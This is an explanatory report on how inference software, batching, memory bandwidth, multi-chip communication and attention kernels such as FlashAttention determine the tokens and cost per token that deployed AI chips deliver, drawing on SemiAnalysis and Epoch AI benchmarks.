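# How inference software, multi-chip systems and cost per token determine deployed AI compute

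## From a chip's specification to the tokens it delivers

Inference is the running of an AI model to produce output, such as an answer or a piece of code, after training has set the numbers inside the model. Language models read and write text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. Most inference runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerator chips. Manufacturers rate these chips in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the peak number of additions and multiplications a chip can do each second. The number of tokens a data centre gets from its chips depends partly on that rating, but also on the software the chips run, the network that connects them and the reply speed the operator promises users.

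A chip's output can change a great deal within weeks, even though its rating stays the same for life. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model on 24 April 2026, and *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked how fast various chips could run it. On release day, Nvidia's B200 chips produced about 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt of data-centre power, with every user receiving 50 tokens per second. By 5 June they produced nearly 500,000. The power allowance per chip, about 2.17 kilowatts including cooling and other overheads, had not changed, so Shan, Quilici and Chen attribute the whole gain of about 1.7 times to software. Output per chip rose from about 650 to about 1,080 tokens per second.

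Output rose by a far larger factor on AMD's MI355X chip, mostly because the first version was so poor. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports 20.4 tokens per second per chip on the day after the model's release and 2,256 on day 26, a 110-fold increase. At the start, a user received only 2.4 tokens per second, well below reading speed, because much of the model ran on generic fallback code. Artificial Analysis, a second benchmarking organisation, reports that ways of serving this model improved almost daily after its release, which agrees with the direction of the SemiAnalysis figures but does not confirm their size.

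The speed promised to each user affects a chip's output even more than that B200 software gain. In *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) plot one configuration in which raising each user's speed about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cuts each chip's output to about a thirtieth, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

### One request through a serving system

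Coding agents, which let a model edit files and run tools over many turns, make demanding requests. An illustrative request in SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* is the twentieth in its session and has about 236,500 input tokens and 390 output tokens.

The serving software first cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. This takes little time for a short question, but an agent sends its whole history again at every turn, and a simple server converts all of it each time. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a change to TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving program, that converts only the text that has changed. On recorded agent traffic for one model, this cut mean processing time from 185 to 11 milliseconds without faster accelerator chips.

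A router then sends the request to a group of chips, and a scheduler determines when the group starts processing it. Those chips already hold the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set by training. The weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with each chip, and its capacity limits how large a model a server can hold. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 2.8 trillion parameters, does not fit on a single eight-chip B200 server, according to Quilici and colleagues. The specification sheet lists memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its HBM, separately from capacity, and a chip can have high capacity but low bandwidth, or the reverse.

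Many large models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which each token uses only a few of many blocks of weights, called experts. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, and each token uses 49 billion of them, or about 3%. The chips must keep all the experts in memory because the next token may need different ones, but they do arithmetic with only a few of them for each token.

The first phase is prefill, in which the chips process the input tokens in parallel. For each token, they store two kinds of intermediate result, keys and values, which every later token will need. With these results stored in the KV cache, the chips don't have to process the earlier text again. In the example, 234,900 tokens are already cached from previous turns and only 1,600 are new. Without the cache, the chips would have had to prefill nearly 150 times as many tokens. This is a good reason to route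 a request to the chips that hold its history, even when others are idle.

Prefill ends with the first token of the reply. Decode, the second phase, generates the rest step by step, because each token depends on the one before it. In every step the chips read weights and KV cache from HBM and do relatively little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth often limits decode more than FLOP/s does. The server turns the tokens back into text and usually streams the text to the user during decode.

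Prefill and decode both consist of kernels, which are programs that each carry out one operation, or several fused operations, on the chip. A conventional serving program launches thousands of kernels one after another, and each launch takes a little time during which the chip may do no useful work.

*Inference Economics of Language Models*, from the research institute Epoch AI, divides the time for one pass through a model into four parts: arithmetic, reading and writing memory, exchanging data between chips, and fixed delays such as kernel launches. Some of these overlap, so the total time is less than their sum. A chip's FLOP/s rating describes only the speed of the arithmetic.

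### Speed for one user and output for all

Serving programs usually combine sequences from many users into a batch and process them together in one step. The number of sequences in a batch is the batch size. Batching lets the chip use each weight it reads from memory for several users, which raises total output, but a larger batch takes longer to process, so each user waits longer for the next token.

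Interactivity is the number of output tokens per second that one user receives once the reply has begun. At 50 tokens per second, a new token arrives every 20 milliseconds. Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a chip or system produces for all users together. During decode the two have a simple relation:

output tokens per second per chip = active sequences per chip × average interactivity

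With 20 active sequences per chip, each generating 50 tokens per second, a chip produces 1,000 output tokens per second. Doubling the batch raises throughput if interactivity, the token rate of each sequence, falls by less than half.

Some published throughput figures count input tokens as well as output tokens. A common test uses 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so the total is nine times the output. The gap is much wider for coding agents, whose input can be hundreds of times as long as the reply. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists separate measures for total, input and output tokens. A ratio between two systems' throughput means little unless both figures use the same measure.

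Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token of the reply. It includes any time in a queue as well as prefill. In production systems for agents, Quilici and colleagues expect the 90th-percentile wait, which nine in ten requests do not exceed, to be 0.2 to 5 seconds. A system can stream tokens quickly but take a long time to send the first one, so SemiAnalysis also divides the number of output tokens by the time for the whole request. If the 390-token reply above arrives at 50 tokens per second after a 2-second wait, it takes 9.8 seconds in all, an effective rate of about 40 tokens per second. Under the same conditions, a 40-token reply has an effective rate of only about 14 tokens per second.

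An operating point is the combination of interactivity and throughput at which an operator runs a system. Engineers find the available points by testing many batch sizes and configurations, then keep those that no other point beats on both measures. These points form the Pareto frontier. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* recommends comparing systems at equal interactivity, because their throughputs may peak at quite different speeds. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) gives the example of a chip with four times a rival's throughput at 5 tokens per second per user. That advantage has little practical value if the application needs faster replies.

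Money largely determines which point an operator picks. Tokenomics, a word better known from cryptocurrency, here means the cost and revenue of producing tokens. An operator pays roughly the same for an hour of a chip's time whether the chip produces many tokens or few. In the configuration that fell from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second, each token therefore costs about thirty times as much at the fast setting. Chen and colleagues compare the choice to one between a city bus and a Ferrari that cost about the same to own, where the bus spreads its cost over dozens of passengers. Some customers do want the extra speed, and AI companies now sell "fast modes" at premium prices.

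### From a stock of chips to delivered tokens

Over a month or a year, the output of a stock of chips is a product of four terms:

tokens delivered = chips × hours available × share of capacity in demand × tokens per second per chip at the chosen operating point

To estimate the tokens delivered in a month, multiply the number of chips by the hours each is available, the share of capacity customers use, and the tokens per second per chip, then by 3,600 to convert hours to seconds. Suppose an operator has 1,000 B200 chips, each available for 700 hours in a month, and customers use 60% of the capacity. At the release-day rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 650 tokens per second per chip, the chips deliver about 1.0 trillion tokens. At the June rate, they deliver about 1.6 trillion with the same hardware and the same 50 tokens per second for each user.

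Most of the engineering acts on the last term. Better kernels shorten each step, and storing weights in fewer bits reduces the data the chip must read. Speculative decoding reduces the number of steps by using a faster method to guess several tokens, which the large model then checks at once. Larger batches let each read of the weights serve more users, and caching context avoids repeated prefill. Faster links between chips let one model run across more of them with less waiting.

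The number of chips depends on manufacturing, purchases and export controls. Faults and maintenance reduce the hours available, and when many chips share one model, one failure can idle the others. Demand varies with the time of day and with price. How an operator divides its hardware also affects how much of it is used. Shan and colleagues point out that specialised chips bought for a fast service may stand idle if few customers pay for it, whereas an operator can move GPUs to other work by changing the software.

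The terms depend on one another. An operator can raise throughput by letting replies slow down, but this may drive away customers and reduce demand. A forecast that multiplies the highest throughput by full demand at all hours will be too high.

A token count also doesn't measure the quality of the output. In the weeks after DeepSeek V4 Pro's release, TensorRT-LLM contained a kernel written for a smaller internal dimension than the model has. Nvidia's engineers had removed the check that would have stopped the program. Shan and colleagues report that, for more than a week, the default settings ran without crashing immediately but corrupted the model's internal state and produced invalid text. A throughput measurement alone would have counted that text as output. Effective inference compute is therefore the *useful* model output that a stock of chips delivers at a stated model quality, speed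 and workload. Tokens-per-second figures cannot be compared without those three conditions.

Hardware specifications can give a better estimate of token throughput than FLOP/s alone. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents an Epoch AI index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to a Russian press report on the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), installed capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.6-fold for peak 8-bit operations. However, the index leaves out software maturity, and when Epoch AI checked it with Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chips reached only about half the modelled throughput. There is no good substitute for running the model to measure the effect of software.

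### InferenceX and AgentX

InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX, measures how fast open models run on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI with many serving programs. It repeats a test when a configuration changes. Each result links to its script and public log, so anyone with the same hardware can rerun the test. SemiAnalysis calls the benchmark vendor-neutral, but AMD and Nvidia have supplied hardware and tuned configurations for it. SemiAnalysis also sells the ownership cost model it uses to calculate its dollar figures.

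AgentX is the InferenceX scenario for coding agents. It replays 393 sessions that people at SemiAnalysis recorded with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The replay keeps the length and timing of each request and the context it shares with earlier ones, but replaces the text with synthetic tokens. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. This is much closer to agent traffic than a fixed test with 8,000 input tokens, although all the sessions come from one firm. Because the text is synthetic, the results don't measure the quality of a model's answers.

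## The memory and arithmetic limits on generating tokens

A chip's memory bandwidth and FLOP/s rating set a minimum time for each decode step, in which the chips generate one token for every sequence in the batch. They can mostly read memory and do arithmetic at the same time, because the weights for the next layer of the model can load while the chips work on the current layer. A step therefore takes about as long as the slower of the two jobs:

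step time = the larger of memory time and arithmetic time

memory time = (weight bytes read + batch size × KV cache bytes per sequence) ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = (2 × active parameters × batch size) ÷ FLOP/s

The factor of 2 arises because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Active parameters are the weights used to process one token, which means all of them in a dense model and a small share in an MoE model. The arithmetic formula leaves out attention, which relates the new token to earlier ones through the KV cache. Attention adds little arithmetic in a short context, but in a long one it can add more than all the weights combined.

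In *Inference Arithmetic*, Finn, who works at the inference seller Doubleword, gives an example using Llama 70B, a dense model from Meta. The model has about 69 billion parameters of one byte each, and the hardware can read 6.7 terabytes (TB) and do 3,958 trillion operations per second, roughly the ratings of two Nvidia H100 chips. With 64 users, reading the 69.3 GB of weights and 16.1 GB of KV cache takes 12.75 milliseconds per step. The arithmetic takes only about 2.2 milliseconds, so the speed of reading memory limits each step.

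The same figures show why operators batch requests. A single user would need only about 0.25 GB of KV cache, but each step would still take 10.4 milliseconds because the chips would have to read all the weights, so that user would get 96 tokens per second. With 64 users, each gets 78 tokens per second, about a fifth less, but together they get about 5,000.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

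Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a program performs per byte it moves from memory. Hardware has a matching ratio, its FLOP/s divided by its bandwidth. In Finn's example this is about 590 operations per byte. A program with a lower intensity leaves the arithmetic units waiting for data, and one with a higher intensity keeps them busy. The roofline model puts this in one formula:

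attainable operations per second = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

The attainable rate, plotted against intensity, rises in a straight line to the chip's peak and then stays flat. Engineers call work on the slope memory-bound and work on the flat part compute-bound.

Memory bandwidth severely limits decode for a single user. Each one-byte weight supports two operations, so the intensity is about 2 and the hardware can use only about 0.3% of its peak arithmetic. In prefill, the chips use each weight for every input token before moving to the next. An input of 1,024 tokens raises the intensity to about 2,000, well past the point where arithmetic becomes the limit. Finn calculates that this prefill takes 36.6 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on arithmetic with the weights. Generating 1,024 tokens of output takes about 13 seconds, although those steps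 also serve the other 63 users.

A large enough batch can make decode compute-bound too. If the KV cache is small enough to ignore, the memory time stays the same as users join a dense model's batch, while the arithmetic time grows with each one. Setting the two equal gives the critical batch size:

critical batch size = (bytes per weight × FLOP/s) ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

The result for Finn's hardware is 295 sequences. The H100 ratings in Epoch AI's 2025 inference paper give about 300, with either 16-bit or 8-bit weights. Eight-bit weights halve the bytes to read, but the H100 also does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so the result stays the same.

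Until a batch reaches the critical size, adding a user barely lengthens each step, so the cost per token falls. Beyond that size, each additional user lengthens the step for everyone and the cost per token stops falling. An operator with more requests than the critical size does better to start another copy of the model on other chips.

### Sparse models and long contexts

An MoE model needs a much larger batch before arithmetic becomes the limit. Each token uses only a few experts, but a large batch contains tokens for nearly all of them, so the chips read almost the whole model in every step. The memory time depends on total parameters and the arithmetic time on active parameters. The critical batch size therefore grows by the ratio between them:

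critical batch size for an MoE model ≈ dense critical batch size × (total parameters ÷ active parameters)

DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 33 times as many total parameters as active ones. On hardware with the same ratio of FLOP/s to bandwidth as in Finn's example, it would need a batch of about 9,600 sequences, again ignoring the KV cache. Few operators have that many requests in progress on one copy of a model.

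Sparsity also affects prefill. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates prefill times for Kimi K2.6, an MoE model with a trillion parameters, on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 connected chips. For one input of 8,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond and reading the weights takes about 0.9. Prefill for a much shorter input would be memory-bound if the input were processed alone. Serving programs can avoid this by processing several inputs together.

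Long contexts can keep decode memory-bound at any batch size. Users in a batch share the weights, but each has a separate KV cache, so adding users increases the cache bytes read in proportion to the arithmetic. If reading one user's cache takes longer than doing that user's arithmetic, a larger batch cannot make decode compute-bound.

Mistral Large 2, for example, is a dense model with 123 billion parameters. Epoch AI puts its KV cache at about 360 kilobytes per token, or 36 GB for a context of 100,000 tokens. The weights take up about 244 GB, so with more than about seven users with contexts that long, the chips read more cache than weights. At an H100's rated speeds, reading one user's cache takes about 11 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for that user's next token takes about 0.7 milliseconds. Doubling the batch doubles both times, so their ratio stays the same.

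How much of the cache different parts of the model share determines how severe this is. Attention has many parallel units, called heads, and in grouped-query attention several heads use the same stored keys and values. The arithmetic intensity of attention during decode is then at most:

2 × heads per group ÷ bytes per stored value

When 12 query heads share each set of keys and values, as in Mistral Large 2, and each number takes two bytes, attention performs 12 operations per byte read from memory. An H100 needs about 300 operations per byte at that precision to keep its arithmetic units busy. Without sharing, attention performs 1 operation per byte, and the chip can use less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity.

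Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.6 use, is an exception. It stores a compressed version of the keys and values and does more arithmetic with it at each step. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 60 kilobytes of cache per token, a sixth of what Mistral Large 2 needs. As a result, decode can become compute-bound at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens, according to the same 2025 paper.

Kimi K2.6 comes close to that boundary. Epoch AI calculates that generating 1,000 tokens for each user after an 8,000-token input takes 868 milliseconds of memory time for the weights, plus about 0.5 milliseconds per user for the KV cache. The arithmetic takes less time than that at every batch size, so decode on its own is always memory-bound. However, the margin is thin. The article gives the arithmetic time as both 0.3 and 0.5 milliseconds per user, and at the higher figure, each additional user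 adds about as much arithmetic time as memory time.

Prefill and decode can also share the hardware, so that the arithmetic for new inputs runs while decode is waiting for memory. The combined work becomes compute-bound at about 869 users per rack, but inputs of 25,000 tokens lower that crossing point to 130 users. The drop comes from prefill, where the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the input length, so it doesn't contradict the Mistral result. A coding agent whose history is already in the cache skips most of that prefill, so its crossing point would be higher.

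### From one user to many on eight B200 chips

The memory limit also gives a ceiling on the speed one user can get. Shan and colleagues calculate it for GLM-5, an MoE model with 744 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai, on a server with eight B200 chips. Together the chips can read 64 TB per second. With 4-bit weights, one token needs about 21 GB of active parameters:

64 TB per second ÷ 21 GB per token ≈ 3,050 tokens per second

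At that speed a token would arrive every third of a millisecond. Actual systems are much slower, because starting and synchronising kernels takes up most of such a short step. In another example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, eight older H200 chips read 38.4 TB per second, and the same model at 8 bits requires reading 42 GB per token, which gives a lower ceiling of about 910 tokens per second. Both ceilings assume that each pass through the model produces one token.

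When a second user joins, the chips may need different experts for that user's token. If each token picks its experts at random, the expected share of expert weights that the chips read in a step is:

share read = 1 − (1 − share used by one token)^batch size

The table applies this formula to GLM-5 on the eight B200s. It treats all 372 GB of weights as expert weights, although every token uses some of them, such as the attention weights. It also leaves out the KV cache and all delays, so the speeds are upper limits.

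| Users | Weights read per step | Weights read per user | Step time | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second for all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 GB | 21 GB | 0.33 ms | 3,050 | 3,050 |
| 8 | 138 GB | 17 GB | 2.2 ms | 460 | 3,700 |
| 64 | 363 GB | 5.7 GB | 5.7 ms | 176 | 11,300 |
| 256 | 372 GB | 1.5 GB | 5.8 ms | 172 | 44,000 |

The first few users share few of the model's weights. Eight users mostly need different experts, so each gets about a seventh of the single-user speed and total output rises by only about 20%. With 64 users, the chips already read nearly the whole model in every step, so going from 64 to 256 users almost quadruples total output and slows each user only slightly. In a dense model like Llama 70B, even the second user shares all the weights.

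In a running system, each user's KV cache, the arithmetic and the traffic between chips all lengthen the step, so the measured trade-off is smoother than the one in the table. On the curve from Shan and colleagues, each user's speed rises from about 25 to 260 tokens per second as each chip's output falls from about 5,900 to 200. The number of active sequences per chip therefore falls about 300-fold. If the throughput figures count only output tokens, it falls from about 236 to 0.8, which means more than one chip per user.

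The article's text does not identify the model or hardware behind this curve. Although the article discusses GLM-5 on B200s elsewhere, the curve may be for a different model or different hardware. The curve shows how steep the trade-off can be in one configuration, and other models and chips will have different curves.

The article does give the conditions for one GLM-5 result, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. On GB300 chips with 4-bit weights and speculative decoding, 12 simultaneous requests each received 154 tokens per second. Throughput per chip was about 240 tokens per second counting both input and output, or about 27 counting only output.

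### Erdil's model of speed and cost

The formulas so far treat a group of chips as one large chip. But chips that share a model must combine partial results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes time even if it carries hardly any data. Ege Erdil's 2025 model for Epoch AI adds these delays and network bandwidth limits, and calculates how fast a language model can run at a given cost per token.

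A simplified version shows why adding chips eventually stops helping. It assumes a dense model, a short context, the critical batch size and unlimited network bandwidth:

step time ≈ 2 × exchanges per step × hop time × (√chips − 1) + weight bytes ÷ (chips × memory bandwidth)

The hop time is how long a message takes to go from one chip to its neighbour, about 1 microsecond. The square root appears because engineers can cut each table of weights both lengthwise and crosswise, so each exchange involves only about the square root of the total number of chips. With more chips, reading the weights takes less time but the exchanges take more.

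Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights would run fastest on 26 H100s, which could generate 234 tokens per second for each user. At each step, the chips exchange data four times in each of the model's 80 layers. A step takes 4.3 milliseconds, with about 2.6 spent on these exchanges and about 1.6 on reading the weights. Adding more chips would make replies slower.

At this fastest point, the step time is approximately:

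3 × (exchanges per step × hop time)^(2/3) × (weight bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)^(1/3)

Speed therefore grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth shortens each step by only about 20%, because the delays between chips remain. Model size matters more, because larger models have more layers and so more exchanges between chips. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the parameter count, as it roughly does in one well-known family of dense models, the step time grows with the square root of the parameter count. A dense model four times as large then runs at about half the speed.

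Some measurements fit these rules well. Google researchers reported best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for versions of PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Applied to the smallest model's time, the square-root rule gives about 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Erdil cautions against reading too much into this agreement, because several effects that the simple rule ignores seem to cancel out. The bandwidth rule fits a comparison between Groq and Nvidia. Groq's chips have up to 80 TB per second of memory bandwidth, against 3.3 for an H100. The cube root of that ratio is about 2.9, and Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips.

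The full version uses this formula:

step time = kernel and network time + the larger of memory time and arithmetic time

Memory time now includes the KV cache and the share of experts that the batch needs. Network time includes the fixed delay of each exchange and the time to transfer the data. Because the data grows with the batch, the critical batch size is no longer always the best choice, and a fast service often needs a smaller one. Even so, the fixed delays usually matter more than network bandwidth. In a typical large model, bandwidth becomes the main network constraint only above about 500 sequences per chip, according to Epoch AI's summary, and no fast service would use batches that large.

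Erdil calculates speed and cost for a grid of batch sizes, numbers of chips and ways of dividing the model among them. Each chip can hold a slice of every layer, some of the experts or some of the layers. Erdil then keeps only the settings on the Pareto frontier of speed and cost.

The frontier can be very steep at its fast end. For DeepSeek-V3 on H100s with speculative decoding, the highest possible speed is 215 tokens per second, with 14 chips serving a single user. At 116 tokens per second per user, 54 chips can serve 247 users. Output per chip rises from about 15 to 530 tokens per second, so nearly doubling the speed takes about 35 times as much hardware per token.

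Memory bandwidth becomes more valuable with long contexts. Once the KV cache accounts for most of the memory traffic, as in the Mistral example, even a service that generates tokens slowly in large batches cannot use the idle arithmetic units, so faster memory helps at every operating point.

The model assumes that all sequences in a batch have the same length, that tokens choose experts independently and equally often, and that chips cannot exchange data while they read memory or calculate. It leaves out the additional communication that attention may need. It also assumes that the fixed delays, about 4 microseconds to start a kernel and 7 to start an exchange, are unavoidable. Newer serving software described by Shan and colleagues overlaps some of this work, so the top speeds in the 2025 results are not a permanent limit for GPUs.

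The fastest provider of Llama 3 70B generated tokens faster at its price than Erdil's model allowed, even with 8-bit weights. Erdil concluded that the provider must be using speculative decoding or something similar, and adding this to the model made its figures agree with the provider's. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the comparison depend on an assumption about how the provider ran its service.

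Later benchmark data also suggest that the assumed hardware efficiency was too high. Erdil assumes that chips sustain 70% of their rated FLOP/s and 75% of their rated memory bandwidth. When Epoch AI fitted its Kimi calculation to 111 InferenceX runs of the earlier Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips, the best fit was 65% of FLOP/s, 30% of bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The 30% isn't directly comparable with Erdil's 75%, because it also includes the time for moving data between chips, which Epoch AI's calculation does not treat separately.

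The effect on speed is still large. For 100 users of Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, the memory formula alone gives a step time of about 0.9 milliseconds. The fitted values raise it to about 8 milliseconds, which cuts each user's speed from about 1,100 to 125 tokens per second before any gain from speculative decoding. Finn's comparison with InferenceMAX results for Llama 70B shows a smaller gap in total output, with systems reaching 20% to 50% of the theoretical throughput. Both checks use SemiAnalysis data, so they are not independent.

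## Kernels, the programs that run on the chip

Deployed systems fall well short of the throughput that their memory bandwidth and FLOP/s ratings would allow, partly because of their kernels. The ratings hold only if data always reaches the arithmetic units in time, which depends on how the kernel moves data around the chip.

An Nvidia B200 contains 148 small processors, called streaming multiprocessors, which work in parallel. Each has 228 kilobytes of shared memory and 256 kilobytes of tensor memory, which holds the results of matrix multiplications. These on-chip memories are much faster than HBM, but together they hold only about 70 megabytes (MB). A kernel therefore cuts large tables of numbers into small blocks, called tiles. It loads a tile from HBM into on-chip memory, does the arithmetic and writes the result back. A well-written kernel also fetches the next tile while the chip works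 on the current one.

Fusing two operations into one kernel avoids writing the intermediate result to HBM and reading it back. Suppose a model has produced a million numbers of two bytes each, and the next two operations add a constant to every number and then set negative results to zero. With a separate kernel for each operation, the chip reads 2 MB, writes a 2 MB intermediate result, reads that result back and writes the final 2 MB, for a total of 8 MB. A fused kernel does both operations while the numbers are on the chip, so it reads 2 MB and writes 2 MB. At a B200's 8 TB per second, this cuts the transfer time from one microsecond to half a microsecond, ignoring a shared cache that can absorb some of the traffic.

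Fusion also removes a kernel launch. Erdil assumes that each launch takes roughly 4 microseconds, so removing one saves eight times as much time as the reduced memory traffic does. With a billion numbers, the reduced memory traffic would save 500 microseconds, and removing the launch would hardly matter.

Engineers can also speed up kernels that are already fused. Some recent models use sparse attention, in which the model processes each new token using only a selection of earlier tokens, chosen by a kernel. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind the serving program SGLang, reports that a new version of this kernel takes 17.5 microseconds with 80,000 input tokens, down from 40.7. Both versions fuse the selection with the lookup of the chosen tokens in the KV cache, so the speedup comes from other changes.

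### FlashAttention

Attention is harder to fuse than simple additions. The chip compares each token's query, a short list of numbers, with the keys of the other tokens, and uses the resulting scores to mix their values:

scores = scale × queries × keys

weights = softmax(scores), separately for each query

output = weights × values

Softmax turns one query's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each weight is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over the whole row.

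A simple program runs a separate kernel for each line and stores the full table of scores. With 32,768 tokens, the table has 1.07 billion entries per attention head, or 2.1 GB at two bytes each. The program writes the scores, reads them for softmax, writes the weights and reads those again. This moves 8.6 GB, which takes a B200 about 1.1 milliseconds. The program spends most of its time moving this temporary table, because the two matrix multiplications take only about 0.24 milliseconds at the chip's rated speed if each query, key and value has 128 numbers. At that size, the queries, keys, values and outputs together take up 34 MB.

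FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, fuses the three steps and never stores the full table. The kernel holds a tile of queries on the chip and loads the keys and values one block at a time. It calculates the scores for each block, uses them and discards them.

The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, and the kernel has not yet seen the later blocks. It solves this with a running softmax. For each query it stores the largest score so far, a running sum and an unfinished output. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, give the standard update for each new block:

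new maximum = the larger of the old maximum and the largest score in the block

correction = e^(old maximum − new maximum)

new sum = correction × old sum + the block's total of e^(score − new maximum)

new output = correction × old output + the block's total of e^(score − new maximum) × value

After the last block, the kernel divides the output by the sum. Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials from growing too large for the number format.

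This example of the rescaling uses powers of 2 instead of e, as the kernels do internally, and a single number for each value. Suppose the first block has scores of 1 and 2 with values of 14 and 7. The maximum is 2, so the two terms are 2^(1−2) = ½ and 2^(2−2) = 1. Their sum is 1.5, and the unfinished output is ½ × 14 + 1 × 7 = 14. The second block has one score of 3 with a value of 21. The maximum rises to 3, so the kernel halves the old sum and output to 0.75 and 7. It then adds 1 to the sum and 21 to the output, which gives 1.75 and 28. The final output is 28 ÷ 1.75 = 16. Ordinary softmax over all three scores gives weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the same output.

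The results agree because subtracting the same number from every score in a row multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels. FlashAttention is therefore exact apart from rounding, unlike methods that skip some tokens.

Fusion saves the most in prefill and training, where many queries share the same keys. During ordinary decode, each sequence has only one new query, so the score table is a single row. The chip then spends most of its time reading the KV cache, and fusion cannot remove those reads.

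### Why faster multiplication needed a new kernel

Later versions of FlashAttention kept this method but changed how it runs on the chip. The second version, from 2023, divided the work better among the processors, and the third, from 2024, overlapped matrix multiplication with softmax on Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100. The current version, for the newer Blackwell chips, came out as a preprint in March 2026.

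Blackwell doubled Hopper's speed at matrix multiplication but not at exponentials. Each multiprocessor in a B200 can do 8,192 operations per clock cycle in its tensor cores, the units for matrix multiplication, but only 16 exponentials. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) calculates that for a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, the two matrix multiplications take 1,024 cycles and the exponentials for softmax take another 1,024. If the kernel did them one after the other, the tensor cores would be idle half the time.

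FlashAttention-4 works on two tiles of queries at once, so the tensor cores can multiply for one while other units calculate softmax for the other. It also calculates about 10% to 25% of each row's exponentials with a polynomial on general arithmetic units. When a row's maximum rises only slightly, the kernel keeps subtracting the old maximum, which avoids a rescaling step and gives the same final result.

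With 16-bit numbers, the kernel reached up to 1,613 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) on a B200, or 71% of the rated peak. It ran up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's own library of kernels, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a general language for writing kernels. The team's web article on *FlashAttention-4* reports that Nvidia has since built many of the same techniques into cuDNN, which now performs about as well.

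The 71% is a peak figure, and utilisation is much lower on other tasks. *FLAMIA* (2026) measured FlashAttention-4 at 889 TFLOP/s on the same type of chip, in a training task with four documents of 4,096 tokens each that included the backward pass training requires. *FLAMIA* presents a competing kernel, so its test is not neutral, but the result still shows that a different workload can lower utilisation substantially.

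In a September 2026 draft, Stashuk and colleagues improved on the best FlashAttention-4 results. Their kernel subtracts a fixed number instead of the running maximum, which makes the rescaling unnecessary. Unusually large or small scores may then fall outside the range the number format can represent. For causal attention, in which each token draws only on earlier tokens, the kernel therefore takes the fixed number from the first block, checks the results and recalculates any tile that fails the check.

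| Kernel on B200 | Task | TFLOP/s | Share of rated peak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fixed-shift kernel | 32,768 tokens | 1,787 | 79% | Stashuk and colleagues |
| FlashAttention-4 | Best result | 1,613 | 71% | Zadouri and colleagues |
| FlashAttention-4 | 32,768 tokens | 1,583 | 70% | Stashuk and colleagues |
| FlashAttention-4 | Training on short documents | 889 | 40% | *FLAMIA* |
| cuDNN | Training on short documents | 751 | 33% | *FLAMIA* |
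| PyTorch's standard function | Training on short documents | 153 | 7% | *FLAMIA* |

The new kernel may not speed up language models much. It was 7.3% faster on average across 24 test cases, but 1.5% slower on the forward pass of causal attention, which most language models use in prefill. One of the three authors, Jay Shah, also worked on FlashAttention-4.

Some of these tasks have little room left for improvement. In a profile of the new kernel with 8,192 tokens and no causal masking, the tensor cores were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing the remaining idle time would raise throughput by less than 4%. A chip can fall short of its rated FLOP/s even when its tensor cores are almost always busy, because the rating assumes a clock speed that the chip may not sustain within its power limit.

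### Launch overhead and CUDA graphs

A fast attention kernel speeds up only one part of a decode step. The chip also loses time at each of the thousands of switches from one kernel to the next. Each new kernel takes time to launch, and it often cannot begin until every part of the previous one has finished. Intermediate results usually have to be written to HBM and read back, because the chip clears its on-chip memory between kernels.

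Launch time matters more when a service promises faster output. If each step produces one token, a service running at 50 tokens per second has 20 milliseconds per step, and a thousand launches at 4 microseconds each would take 4 of those milliseconds. At 500 tokens per second, each step has only 2 milliseconds, so the same launches would take twice the time available.

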